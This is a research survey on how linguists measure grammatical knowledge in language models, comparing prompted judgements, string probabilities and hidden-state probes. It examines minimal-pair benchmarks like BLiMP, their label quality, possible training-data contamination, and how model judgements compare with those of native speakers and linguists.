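Leivada and colleagues were right that the retest had changed the comparison with people, but the two designs can support different conclusions. Prompting shows whether a particular model, with a particular prompt, can give the judgements a speaker would. The 2023 result was a good reason not to replace speakers with text-davinci-003, but it doesn't show that the model hadn't learned the grammar. Pair probabilities are a better test of that. The fairest comparison in the exchange gave people and models the same instructions, and its result depended on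 the model. However, the original sentences were online, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

### What a question adds to the test

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) measures how much of the information in a model's probabilities is missing from its answers. A researcher can compare the probabilities of *is* and *are* directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote that phrase in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities there. If the model reported its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same result. Word prediction is a useful test of prompting because the right answer is whatever the model itself predicts.

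Hu and Levy tried this on six models, three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and three from Google's Flan-T5 family. They also tested the models on 735 minimal pairs, by comparing string probabilities and by asking questions in three wordings. Probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The answers correlated less with the probabilities as the task and wording moved further from plain word prediction. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences of a pair than when they asked about one sentence at a time, at least for models that scored above chance.

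Hu and Levy concluded that a failure on prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical generalization. They suggest treating string probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected any such distinction for models, because extra time doesn't help them. Hu and Levy's results don't refute him, since answers and string probabilities come from the same network, but they show that failing on one measure doesn't imply failing on the other. The experiments were limited to prompts without worked examples, and they excluded chat models because OpenAI didn't release those models' probabilities.

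The extra demand is hardest on small models, as the title of *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) indicates. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) reports preliminary tests in which base models struggled to produce ungrammatical sentences on request. They seemed to learn to separate grammar from meaning after further training on a small set of instructions and answers, even though the set contained no grammaticality judgements. Lupyan compares base models to his five-year-old, who uses language very well but can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

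Ziv and colleagues have doubts about how to interpret a model's correct answers as well as its incorrect ones. Asking a model about a sentence amounts to comparing the probabilities of *yes* and *no* after a text, and those probabilities depend on the wording and the chat interface. Ziv and colleagues see no particular reason to think that the answer reflects an internal notion of correctness, if the model has one at all. A correct answer may still be good enough when the model is used as a stand-in, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model has learned.

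### Nine readouts compared

Hu and Levy counted a single-sentence judgement as correct only if *Yes* was more probable than *No* for a grammatical sentence and less probable for an ungrammatical one. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, instead compared the answers for the two sentences of a pair. They asked about each sentence separately, divided the probability of *Yes* by the combined probability of *Yes* and *No*, and chose the sentence with the higher result.

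Suppose the share for "yes" is 0.95 for the good sentence and 0.80 for the bad one. The model would say yes to both, so Hu and Levy's scoring would count one answer as wrong. Comparing the two shares would still pick the right sentence. A general bias towards yes raises both shares and largely cancels, much as the probability of the message cancels when a linguist compares string probabilities within a pair.

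Ide and colleagues compared nine readouts on the English pairs in BLiMP and on a similar Chinese collection. Three were the raw and length-adjusted log probabilities of the sentence alone. Three more scored the whole text of a template that puts the sentence after "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable". A seventh used a template containing both sentences. The last two were the *Yes* comparison and a question asking the model to choose between sentences labelled A and B. The table gives the accuracy of four of these readouts for the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model.

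| Readout | English, base | English, tuned | Chinese, base | Chinese, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the sentence | 79.6% | 77.1% | 83.2% | 80.4% |
| Log probability in a template | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| Choice between A and B | 77.4% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Comparison of *Yes* | 73.6% | 88.9% | 76.3% | 76.9% |

Comparing *Yes* was the best readout in English for five of the six models, and two of them slightly exceeded the human figure of 88.6%. In Chinese, the template was the best readout for every model. Instruction tuning made a big difference for Llama-3 in English, but Qwen2's base version reached 89.0% and its tuned version only 86.8%. A linguist therefore can't choose a readout from the type of model alone.

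Asking models to choose between A and B worked poorly, partly because the models were biased towards one of the letters. This complicates Hu and Levy's finding that showing both sentences helps. Showing both may help a model that has to give a definite verdict, but asking about each sentence separately and then comparing the results worked better.

The best readouts also had different weaknesses. The *Yes* comparison was better at subject-verb agreement, while the template was better at ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) and quantifiers. Combining their votes raised Qwen2's accuracy in English to 90.2%. Both did poorly on pairs whose bad sentence has the same words as the good one in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?". Average accuracy was 71.6% on such paradigms and 87.9% on the others, compared with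 83.1% and 89.7% for humans. A linguist who relied on a single readout might therefore mistake its weaknesses for gaps in the model's grammar.

### Bias in newer models

Later models answer direct questions about grammar much better than models from 2022 did. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and a large instruction-tuned Llama model typically rated grammatical sentences 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones 1 or 2. GPT-4 was perfect on two English constructions and scored 83% on sentences such as "What did Ann buy and Bob sell?", in which one question word belongs to both verbs. It scored only 29% on the same construction in Norwegian.

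Models still lean towards particular answers, but the direction now varies. On sets of yes-no questions, *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards no in every model tested, though larger and instruction-tuned models tended to be less biased. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme biases in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models, some towards yes and others towards no. The second paper tested logic, so it doesn't show how strong the bias would be for grammar, but a linguist can't assume that a newer model is neutral.

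A linguist can measure a model's bias towards yes or no by asking about equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and counting the yes answers, but finding the source of the bias takes further tests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that a yes can reflect the model's verdict, the word *yes* itself, or the position of that option in the prompt. The study varied these independently in 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas with ten leading models, and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer. A grammar test could do the same by asking whether a sentence is grammatical, asking separately whether it is ungrammatical, and swapping the order of the options. A model that says yes to both questions has not given a usable judgement.

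Repeating the questions also matters. *M-GATE* (2026) tested models on deliberately difficult grammar questions in many languages, with 100 two-way items per language. A model's best and worst scores over three runs in the same language differed by a median of 22 percentage points, about twice what chance variation would produce. A single run on hard material, which is the kind linguists tend to care about, can therefore be badly misleading. Nearly all models scored at or below chance in Khmer, Japanese, Polish, Tagalog and Fijian. The questions differed between languages, so these scores don't show that models know less Polish than Nepali, which most of them passed.

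### Reading the hidden states

Ziv and colleagues allowed that research into the inner workings of language models might eventually uncover a notion of correctness there. This is what probes for grammaticality look for. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. In the six base models that Wang and colleagues studied, each list has between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. Their probe takes the hidden state h at the last token, usually the full stop, and calculates

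p(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b).

The term w · h multiplies each number in the list by its own weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant, not the language model.

Wang and colleagues wanted to keep existing grammar benchmarks for testing, so they made their own training data. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books and damaged each one by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Shuffling, for example, turned "Have you been reading Spencer?" into "you reading Spencer Have been?". They then trained the probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions. A language model used to check a sample classified about 6% of the damaged sentences as acceptable, so the labels were not perfect.

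Wang and colleagues then tested the probe on benchmarks that were not in its training data and that contain much subtler errors. They had trained the probe only on English. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google. Each cell gives the result for average log probability per token first and for the probe second.

| Test sentences | AUC on single sentences | Accuracy on pairs |
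|---|---|---|
| English (BLiMP) | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.88 |
| Dutch | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.86 → 0.84 |
| Chinese | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.62 → 0.75 |
| Russian | 0.47 → 0.65 | no pairs |

The probe separated single sentences better than probability did in every row, but its advantage on pairs was less reliable. In Dutch, probability did better for all four models that Wang and colleagues tested, and in English it did better on ellipsis for all six. This makes sense because a minimal pair removes most of what makes probability a poor measure, which leaves less for the probe to correct.

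The probe might detect oddness in general rather than ungrammaticality. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was substantially worse than probability at picking the more plausible sentence, as a detector of grammaticality should be. Its scores also correlated only moderately with probability, and adding probability as an input did not consistently improve it. The probe classified single sentences more accurately than the same models did when prompted with examples. The two smallest models' prompted judgements on BLiMP were close to random.

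Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 base models. They took the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. This difference gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe classifies a new sentence by its position along that direction. They trained the probe on examples from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, tested it on BLiMP, and counted a paradigm as a success if the probe clearly beat one trained on shuffled labels. The smallest model succeeded on 13% of the 67 paradigms and the best on 94%.

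On pairs, the probe ranged from 13.4 percentage points less accurate than probability to 6.9 points more accurate, and the comparison generally favoured the probe in larger models. Larger models may therefore hold information about grammar that their probabilities don't fully reflect. But Li and Kim set a low bar for success. In the five models with the strongest signals, accuracy on single English sentences averaged only about 67%. Wang and colleagues did better, partly because they trained a more flexible classifier and picked the best layer, while Li and Kim always used the last one.

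Li and Kim's controls are more informative than their accuracy figures. They trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical. Accuracy on new sentences fell by at most 3.2 points. They also compared positions within a sentence and found a signal at the error but not at the word before it. Finally, they averaged the directions that separate sentences by properties such as plausibility and truth, and removed that average from the grammaticality direction. The probe worked about as well as before, but removing a direction averaged from other grammaticality probes made it useless.

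### Why finding information is not enough

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. Ide and colleagues raise this problem for tests that require a trained classifier, because it is hard to tell what the model knows from what the classifier learned from its labelled examples. Wang and colleagues' design reduces this risk, since a weighted sum has little capacity to learn English grammar by itself, and it is hard to see how it could learn agreement from sentences with random words added.

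Even if the information does come from the model, it may have no effect on which word the model predicts next. Li and Kim acknowledge that information in the hidden states does not necessarily reach the output, and that nobody has yet established a causal link between their direction and the model's representation of sentence structure. To test whether the information affects predictions, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the predictions change too.

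Training data for large models probably include grammar lessons and linguistics papers, possibly even the paper that introduced BLiMP. Li and Kim avoided chat models partly for this reason, but base models may have been trained on such texts too. A model's internal distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences may therefore come partly from texts about grammar, and that part would not help a linguist asking what a child could learn from ordinary speech.

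### Choosing a readout for each use

When a model stands in for speakers, the best readout is the one that agrees most closely with them on similar constructions. For English sentence pairs and an open instruction-tuned model, comparing the probability of *Yes* is a good first choice. If a company provides only the model's answers, the linguist can repeat the question and compare how often the model answers yes for each sentence. Even text-davinci-003, which accepted most bad sentences, accepted good ones more often. If the sentences don't come in pairs and the model's hidden states are available, a probe is worth trying.

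Learnability claims are best tested with probabilities on minimal pairs. The models that matter most for these claims are small base models, which are bad at answering questions about language. Probes are also weakest in small models, and they need examples labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Dentella and colleagues point out that children receive no systematic correction of this kind. The labels train only the probe, but a linguist who uses a probe to argue that a model has learned a distinction still has to show that the model uses it.

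For a simulated learner, the readout should resemble the planned experiment on people. If participants will choose between two sentences, comparing probabilities is a natural match. If they will rate sentences one at a time, a prompted rating or a probe is closer. The readout does not need to be as reliable here as for the other two uses, because the experiment will reveal its mistakes. But if the predicted effect disappears when the linguist rewords the prompt, it is probably not worth recruiting participants to look for it.

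## Test sentences and the labels they carry

A readout shows which sentence in a pair a model favours. Someone has to write the pairs and decide which sentence in each is the good one, and their mistakes look like strengths or weaknesses of the model. Much of the evidence on English comes from one collection of pairs, BLiMP.

### Making 67,000 pairs

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote a template for each of the 67 paradigms in *BLiMP*. The template fixes the order of the phrases in both sentences of a pair, and a program fills the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries to generate 1,000 pairs per paradigm. Each entry has tags for properties such as number, animacy and the kind of object a verb takes, so that the program doesn't accidentally break a second rule. The paradigms belong to 12 broader phenomena, nearly all of which appear in syntax textbooks.

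The program sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues consider this harmless because both sentences of a pair are equally odd.

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked about 20 American English speakers to choose between the two sentences in five pairs from each paradigm. For 96.4% of these pairs, most raters chose the sentence labeled as good. Individual raters did so 88.6% of the time. The researchers dropped two paradigms in which the majority agreed with the label on fewer than four of the five pairs. People therefore checked about one pair in 200, and the remaining labels depend on the templates being right.

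### What an average hides

One of the easiest paradigms tests whether a reflexive pronoun matches its subject in number. It contrasts "Many teenagers were helping themselves" with "Many teenagers were helping herself". GPT-2 chose the good sentence in 100% of the pairs, and people chose it in 99% of their judgements.

One of the hardest contrasts these two sentences:

- Good: "Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore."
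- Bad: "Martin did find out that every cashier that shouldn't drink wore."

In the first sentence, *what* is the object of *wore*, so nothing needs to follow the verb. In the second, *wore* has no object. Linguists call the empty position after the verb a gap and the word that belongs there its filler. People chose the good sentence 75% of the time, and GPT-2 chose it 56% of the time. White and Arase tested seven newer base models, including Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, which chose it 33.9% of the time on average.

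Failing one paradigm barely changes the overall score, because each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms counts equally. If a model fell from 90% to 30% on one paradigm, its average would drop by 0.9 points. Averages over a single phenomenon can hide failures too. GPT-2 scored 81.5% on BLiMP as a whole and 81.3% on the seven paradigms about fillers and gaps, but only 56% on two of those seven. A linguist studying questions in embedded clauses has to look up the scores for those two.

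### Labels that speakers reject

A pair's label support is the share of native speakers who prefer the sentence it marks as acceptable. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* calculates it from BLiMP's released ratings, which cover 348 pairs. For 19 of them, at most half the raters chose the intended sentence. Raters split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", for example. A model that gets this pair wrong may be as close to English speakers' judgments as one that gets it right.

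Examples from linguists' own articles can have the same problem. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) recommend LI-Adger, a collection of sentences drawn from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook, with ratings for every sentence. LI-Adger labels "Sarah counted the change accurately" as good and "Sarah accurately counted the change" as bad. Speakers rated them 1.23 and 1.21 standard deviations above average, so they don't seem to share the linguist's judgment that the second sentence is bad.

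Some test sets also contain clerical errors. The files of QFrBLiMP, a Quebec French test, have the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in swapped columns, and 18 of its 1,711 pairs consist of two identical sentences. Anyone who misses the swap will count a model as correct when it prefers the ungrammatical sentence.

### Templates and simple baselines

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object mainly that all the sentences in a paradigm have nearly the same structure. In four of BLiMP's six paradigms for subject-verb agreement, the subject stands right next to the verb. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore get all six right by making the verb agree with the first noun, without identifying the subject.

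Simple rules that refer only to the position or presence of words can often pick out the grammatical sentence. One such rule was written for each paradigm in BLiMP, and the rules averaged 84.35% and were perfect on 14 paradigms. On Zorro, a similar test with a vocabulary suited to child-directed speech, one paradigm can be solved by choosing the sentence whose third word from the end is *the*.

The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the rules, and they chose a rule for each paradigm separately, though the same rule often worked for more than one. A model learning from text has neither advantage. The 84% therefore shows that a model could score high by using simple rules, but not that models actually do so. Warstadt and colleagues had already tried a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. Trained on 3.1 billion words of newspaper text, it scored only 61.2%.

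The comparison with small models is more damaging. BabyBERTa is a small transformer trained on about five million words of speech to children. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same text, one using the words and the other their parts of speech. At least one of them beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's paradigms. On LI-Adger, a model that looks at only three words at a time matched the BabyBERTa models when scored with SLOR, which corrects for sentence length and word frequency.

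In claims about learnability, a model's success is supposed to count for more than a failure. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that success counts only if the test has no shortcut. If a model that can't represent sentence structure does equally well, the score isn't evidence that structure was learnable from the training data.

LI-Adger has eight versions of each sentence type with different words, so it can also be used to check consistency. Human ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations within a set of eight, and the neural models' scores varied by 0.45 to 0.55, so word choice affected the models' scores more than human ratings. However, LI-Adger is much smaller than BLiMP, and its sentences are not sorted by phenomenon. SCaMP, a 2025 English collection that Li and Kim used alongside BLiMP, is another option. It has 134 sets of pairs, twice as many as BLiMP.

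### New words in the old templates

BLiMP's vocabulary is small for 67,000 pairs. White and Arase count 2,607 distinct content words, and the 20 most common make up 14% of all occurrences. Their rebuilt version, FreqBLiMP, uses 6,304 to 15,111 words, depending on the frequency level. Its very rare words each occur at most about once in six million words of English.

The table gives the accuracy of the seven base models, measured with string probability.

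| Model | Original BLiMP | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 79.9% | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.4% | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.1% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.9% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.5% | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% |

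Size makes almost no difference here, and none of these models is clearly ahead of GPT-2, which scored 81.5% in 2019. Models have probably learned more English grammar since then. The pairs themselves probably limit how high models can score on string probability, since the same models often do better when asked for a *Yes* instead.

Four of the seven models lost more accuracy when the original sentences were replaced with new ones made of common words than when the common words were replaced with very rare ones. The losses were concentrated in a few paradigms. One contrasts adjectives like *fun*, as in "Julia wasn't fun to talk to", with adjectives like *unlikely*, which can't appear there. Average accuracy fell from 71.0% on the original pairs to 46.8% on the new ones. In an example from White and Arase, the correct sentence "All girls are tedious to treasure" is paired with an incorrect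 one containing *supposed to*, a phrase so familiar that models prefer the incorrect sentence.

Rarer words had very different effects on different phenomena. The next table gives accuracy with common words first and very rare words second. The *Yes* column leaves out Gemma-4-E4B, which was close to chance with that readout.

| Phenomenon | String probability | Comparing *Yes* |
|---|---|---|
| Argument structure (which verbs take objects) | 74.8% → 70.7% | 87.3% → 77.3% |
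| Agreement of reflexives | 97.6% → 92.7% | 97.8% → 92.2% |
| Islands (phrases that question words can't leave) | 62.8% → 59.3% | 64.4% → 59.0% |
| Fillers and gaps | 72.9% → 72.2% | 69.6% → 70.4% |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 92.5% → 93.2% | 92.8% → 93.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 83.4% → 85.8% | 92.0% → 94.4% |

Subject-verb agreement improved with rare words because common words can mislead the models. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the plural *sergeants* stands right before the verb, and "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence. Replacing *sergeants* with the rarer *zombis* gives the models less reason to prefer *have*. Another noun in a relative clause before the verb lowered the models' scores by 24 points with common words and by 17 with very rare ones.

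The test sentences themselves account for some of the models' decline elsewhere. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms, and at least two of them agreed with the label on 82.4%. In the paradigms where models got worse, the speakers answered "can't decide" for 15.6% of pairs with common words and 32.5% of pairs with very rare ones. For example, they didn't know that an *opa* is a grandfather, so they couldn't choose between *himself* and *itself*. When White and Arase kept only the pairs whose labels people supported, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

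### Tests for other languages

Translating BLiMP into another language doesn't work well. CLiMP, an early Chinese test, took its vocabulary from a translation of BLiMP's, and *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) notes that it covers fewer phenomena than BLiMP because Chinese words change form so little. Later tests use several approaches that start from the language itself.

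| Test | Language | Source of the pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP | 101 languages | Grammatically annotated texts and tables of word forms | Subject agreement |
| SLING | Chinese | Altered sentences from annotated texts | 38 paradigms |
| BLiMP-NL | Dutch | Ten handwritten pairs per paradigm and 90 semi-automatic ones, which people checked | 84 paradigms |
| BLiMP-RO | Romanian | About ten handwritten pairs per phenomenon and up to 120 from a language model, which speakers checked | 50 phenomena |

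Generating test sentences automatically covers the most languages but tests only a small part of their grammar. MultiBLiMP can cover 101 languages because a program can find the subject and verb in an annotated text and swap the verb form. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MultiBLiMP's Romanian part has 2,056 pairs, which no native speakers have judged. That part leaves out much of the Romanian grammar that interests linguists, such as negative concord, in which "nobody came" is literally "nobody not has come", and the marking of some direct objects with the word *pe*.

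Popa and colleagues had at least 50 speakers judge every handwritten pair in BLiMP-RO. The speakers chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. Two models trained on Romanian scored 90% and 92%, while two larger multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and Salamandra-7B, scored 82%. On MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs, which test agreement, all four scored between 94% and 98%. Judged on agreement alone, the multilingual models would seem nearly as good a stand-in for Romanian speakers as the Romanian models.

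Popa and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, which shows what to expect for languages with little text. They used captions of children's videos and a mixture of children's books, subtitles and speech to children. With a million words, the models chose the right sentence in 65% to 71% of the handwritten pairs. With all the captions, about ten million words, they reached 73% to 77%, but they still scored only 59% to 60% on reflexives and their antecedents, not far above chance.

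Accuracy rose by about nine points for each tenfold increase in text. The experiment didn't test beyond ten million words, but if that rate continued, a model would need several hundred million to reach 92%. Many languages have far less text than that. A small model trained on what exists may still help to test a learnability claim, but it can't replace speakers. A large multilingual model may do better, but to find out, the linguist would have to collect the speaker judgements that the model was meant to make unnecessary.

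### Published examples in the training data

Linguistics papers contain many example sentences, with an asterisk in front of the unacceptable ones. A model trained on these papers may repeat the linguists' judgements. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, found that test items can get into training data when the test's creators take them from the internet, when other websites copy them, or when papers and blogs quote them as examples.

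Having a test sentence in the training data could raise or lower a model's score. A model that has learned what the asterisk means can repeat the published judgment when asked whether the sentence is grammatical. But the model may also assign the bad sentence a higher probability because that sentence appeared in its training data.

It is difficult to measure how often test items appear in a model's training data. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for items from tests of reasoning about text. It counted an item as present only if a sequence of 13 words matched, since a short sentence like "The man is asleep" appears in any large collection by coincidence. It rarely found the test items. But the good sentences in BLiMP average 7.7 words, so the same search would miss nearly all of them. Searching for a bad sentence together with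 its asterisk would be more informative.

Researchers can't always search the data a model was trained on. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) searched for its test sentences in C4, a large collection of web text, because the index of its models' training data was inaccessible. When companies don't release their training data, researchers can't search it at all.

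Memorized sentences probably contribute little to the average BLiMP score, though the evidence is indirect. FreqBLiMP contains new sentences built from the same templates. If models had memorized BLiMP, their accuracy should have collapsed on these sentences, but the median loss was 1.6 points. Most of the loss came from a few paradigms where the new wording changed how the two sentences compared. A model could still have learned the contrast itself from a textbook.

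The risk may be greater for languages with little text, since a grammar book could be a large share of a model's training text in the language. *LingGym* (2025) built multiple-choice questions from reference grammars whose source files are openly available online. Every model scored above the 25% expected from guessing when given only the sentences, with no explanation of the language, and larger models scored higher. *LingGym* takes this as evidence of contamination, though models might also have recognized words from related languages or ruled out implausible options.

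One way to avoid testing a model on sentences it may have seen in training is to invent new rules. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) invented variants of English, including one whose word order depends on a rule about odd and even numbers, and found none of that variant's distinctive prompts or answers in eight large text collections. The results show that a model can follow a new rule when given one, but not whether it learned a rule of real English from ordinary text.

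### What a score says about one contrast

White and Arase's seven models averaged 95.5% on the new pairs with common words in the paradigm that contrasts "Christina forgot that all plays that win worry Dana" with "Christina forgot who all plays that win worry Dana". Nothing is missing from the clause after *who*, so a high score seems to show that the models know a question word needs a gap.

The paradigm with Martin and the cashier tests the same relationship, but with the question word as the correct choice, and the models averaged 13.5% on the new pairs. A model that always preferred *that* to a question word would score 100% on the first paradigm and 0% on the second. Warstadt and colleagues noticed this imbalance in 2019 and warned that a conclusion about one grammatical concept requires evidence from several paradigms.

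In the published examples for five of the seven filler-gap paradigms, only the bad sentence contains a question word such as *who* or *what*. In the other two, only the good sentence does. A model that always chose the sentence without a question word would therefore score 5/7, or 71%. The seven models averaged 72.9% overall, with more than 90% on each of the five paradigms and less than 25% on each of the other two.

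The models may still be sensitive to gaps. It could be that *what* is so much less probable than *that* after a verb like *find out* that the missing object can't make up the difference. The linguist could test this by comparing how surprising the full stop after *wore* is in the two sentences. If it is much more surprising in the sentence with *that*, the models are sensitive to the missing object even though they give the wrong sentence a higher probability.

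A score from 1,000 pairs is precise, but it covers only one template, one vocabulary and one readout. Even if the score is high, the model may not have a general rule. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) examined how language models encode the German words for *the*, which vary with gender and case, and found signs of memorized combinations in every model it analysed. Its method could, however, miss a rule spread across many parts of a model. A linguist relying on a model for one contrast should therefore also write the mirror-image paradigm, vary the sentence structure, and have speakers judge a sample of the pairs before looking at the model's answers.

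## Agreement with human judgements

Speakers who judge a sample of test pairs will reject some of the labels and disagree with one another. How closely a model should match their judgements therefore depends on how closely people agree, and every model score needs a human score for comparison.

### How far people agree

Linguists usually publish their own judgements after checking them informally with colleagues. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, tested how often ordinary speakers share these judgements. They drew 150 sentences marked as unacceptable or doubtful in *Linguistic Inquiry* articles from 2001 to 2010, and matched each with a more acceptable counterpart. They prepared eight versions of each pair and recruited 936 people. Some rated sentences on a seven-point scale, some rated them relative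 to a reference sentence, and some chose between the two sentences of a pair.

Speakers agreed with the linguists on 85% to 99% of the contrasts, depending on the task and the statistical test. Sprouse and colleagues settled on 95%, with a margin of error of just over five points. Their figure excludes about half of the journal's English examples, including judgements about what a pronoun can refer to and whether a sentence has two meanings.

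In *SNAP judgments*, Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016) used ratings to test 100 other contrasts from the same volumes. All 100 differences went in the direction the linguists had reported, and 92 were statistically significant. Their sizes varied continuously from very large to almost zero, and in seven contrasts the two sentences differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. An asterisk marking a sentence as unacceptable doesn't show whether 55% or 100% of speakers would prefer the other sentence.

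Agreement looks much worse when people judge sentences one at a time. In *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, Juzek and Häussler (2020) took 50 starred and 50 unstarred sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and had 111 Americans rate them from 1 to 7. The average rating fell on the wrong side of the midpoint for 20 of the 100 sentences. For individual ratings, they calculated a Cohen's kappa of 0.457, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement is 50% here because half the sentences were starred, so about 73% of the ratings matched the linguist's mark.

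Both results can be right, because a pair test is easier to pass. Suppose speakers give a starred sentence 5.0 out of 7 and its counterpart 5.8. The pair counts as agreement if the difference is reliable, but the starred sentence alone counts as disagreement. Juzek and Häussler argue that linguists need single-sentence agreement too, since they compare sentences across pairs and articles, and many of their acceptable examples have no counterpart. Some of the gap may also arise because the linguists marked grammaticality while the participants reported acceptability, although the researchers had excluded sentences with known sources of confusion.

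English is probably a favourable case, since so many linguists can check each other's English examples. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, tested published Hebrew and Japanese contrasts, and about half did not replicate. Because they chose contrasts they already found questionable, that rate can't be generalised to all Hebrew and Japanese judgements.

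These figures limit how often a model that stands in for speakers should agree with linguists. If speakers agree with linguists on 95% of contrasts, a model that agrees with linguists on 100% differs from speakers on the other 5%.

### What to count as agreement

Accuracy can't show whether a model makes the same choices as people. Suppose that in a set of 100 pairs, most speakers choose the intended sentence in 90, and a model also chooses it in 90. The model agrees with most speakers on all 100 pairs if the ten exceptions are the same, but on only 80 if they are all different.

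A correlation with graded ratings shows whether the model ranks sentences in roughly the same order as people do. It tends to be high when the test mixes excellent sentences with terrible ones, even if the model gets the close comparisons wrong. Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model since retired, to rate sentences such as "Someone laughed the man" and "Someone made the man laugh". English allows the first pattern with verbs like *roll* but not with *laugh*, and many verbs fall in between. For each verb, the researchers calculated how much the model preferred one pattern over the other and compared this with adults' preferences. The correlation was 0.92, one of the highest on record.

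The subtraction cancels the yes-bias that Dentella and colleagues had found in this model, and the wide variation among verbs also helps. The result applies to only one small part of English grammar, and nobody can extend it with the same model because OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-002. Ambridge and Blything had not yet tested it on invented verbs when it was withdrawn, so they used a less capable replacement.

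Linguists can also ask whether a model's answers would lead to the same conclusion as human judgements in a statistical test. That depends on how many answers they collect and how they analyse them. If a model answers each question 50 times, even a slight preference can become statistically significant, although the answers come from one system rather than 50 speakers.

### ChatGPT against linguists and laypeople

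In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) gave ChatGPT the same three tasks that Sprouse and colleagues had given people. Removing two duplicates left 148 contrasts and 2,355 different sentences. They used the version of ChatGPT available in February 2023, told it to act as a linguist, and ran every item 50 times in separate sessions. They counted ChatGPT as agreeing with linguists on a contrast if its preference for the sentence linguists judged better was statistically significant. The ranges in the table come from using different tests.

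| Task | Correlation between ChatGPT and laypeople | ChatGPT agrees with linguists | Laypeople agree with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating against a reference sentence | 0.69 | 73–91% | 86–92% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.72 | 75–95% | 87–93% |
| Choosing between two sentences | 0.39 | 88–89% | 91–94% |

In both rating tasks, ChatGPT's lowest figure comes from a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between the eight versions of a contrast. The simpler tests pool all the answers, so a strong preference in six versions can outweigh a reversal in the other two. Laypeople's figures depended much less on the choice of test. ChatGPT's ratings probably depended more on the particular words in a sentence than laypeople's did, as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues had found with smaller models.

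Qiu and colleagues took their overall estimate from the mixed-effects result for the forced-choice task, which gives 89% for ChatGPT and 91% for laypeople. People and ChatGPT also picked the intended sentence about equally often (89% and 88% of the time), but their choices correlated at only 0.39.

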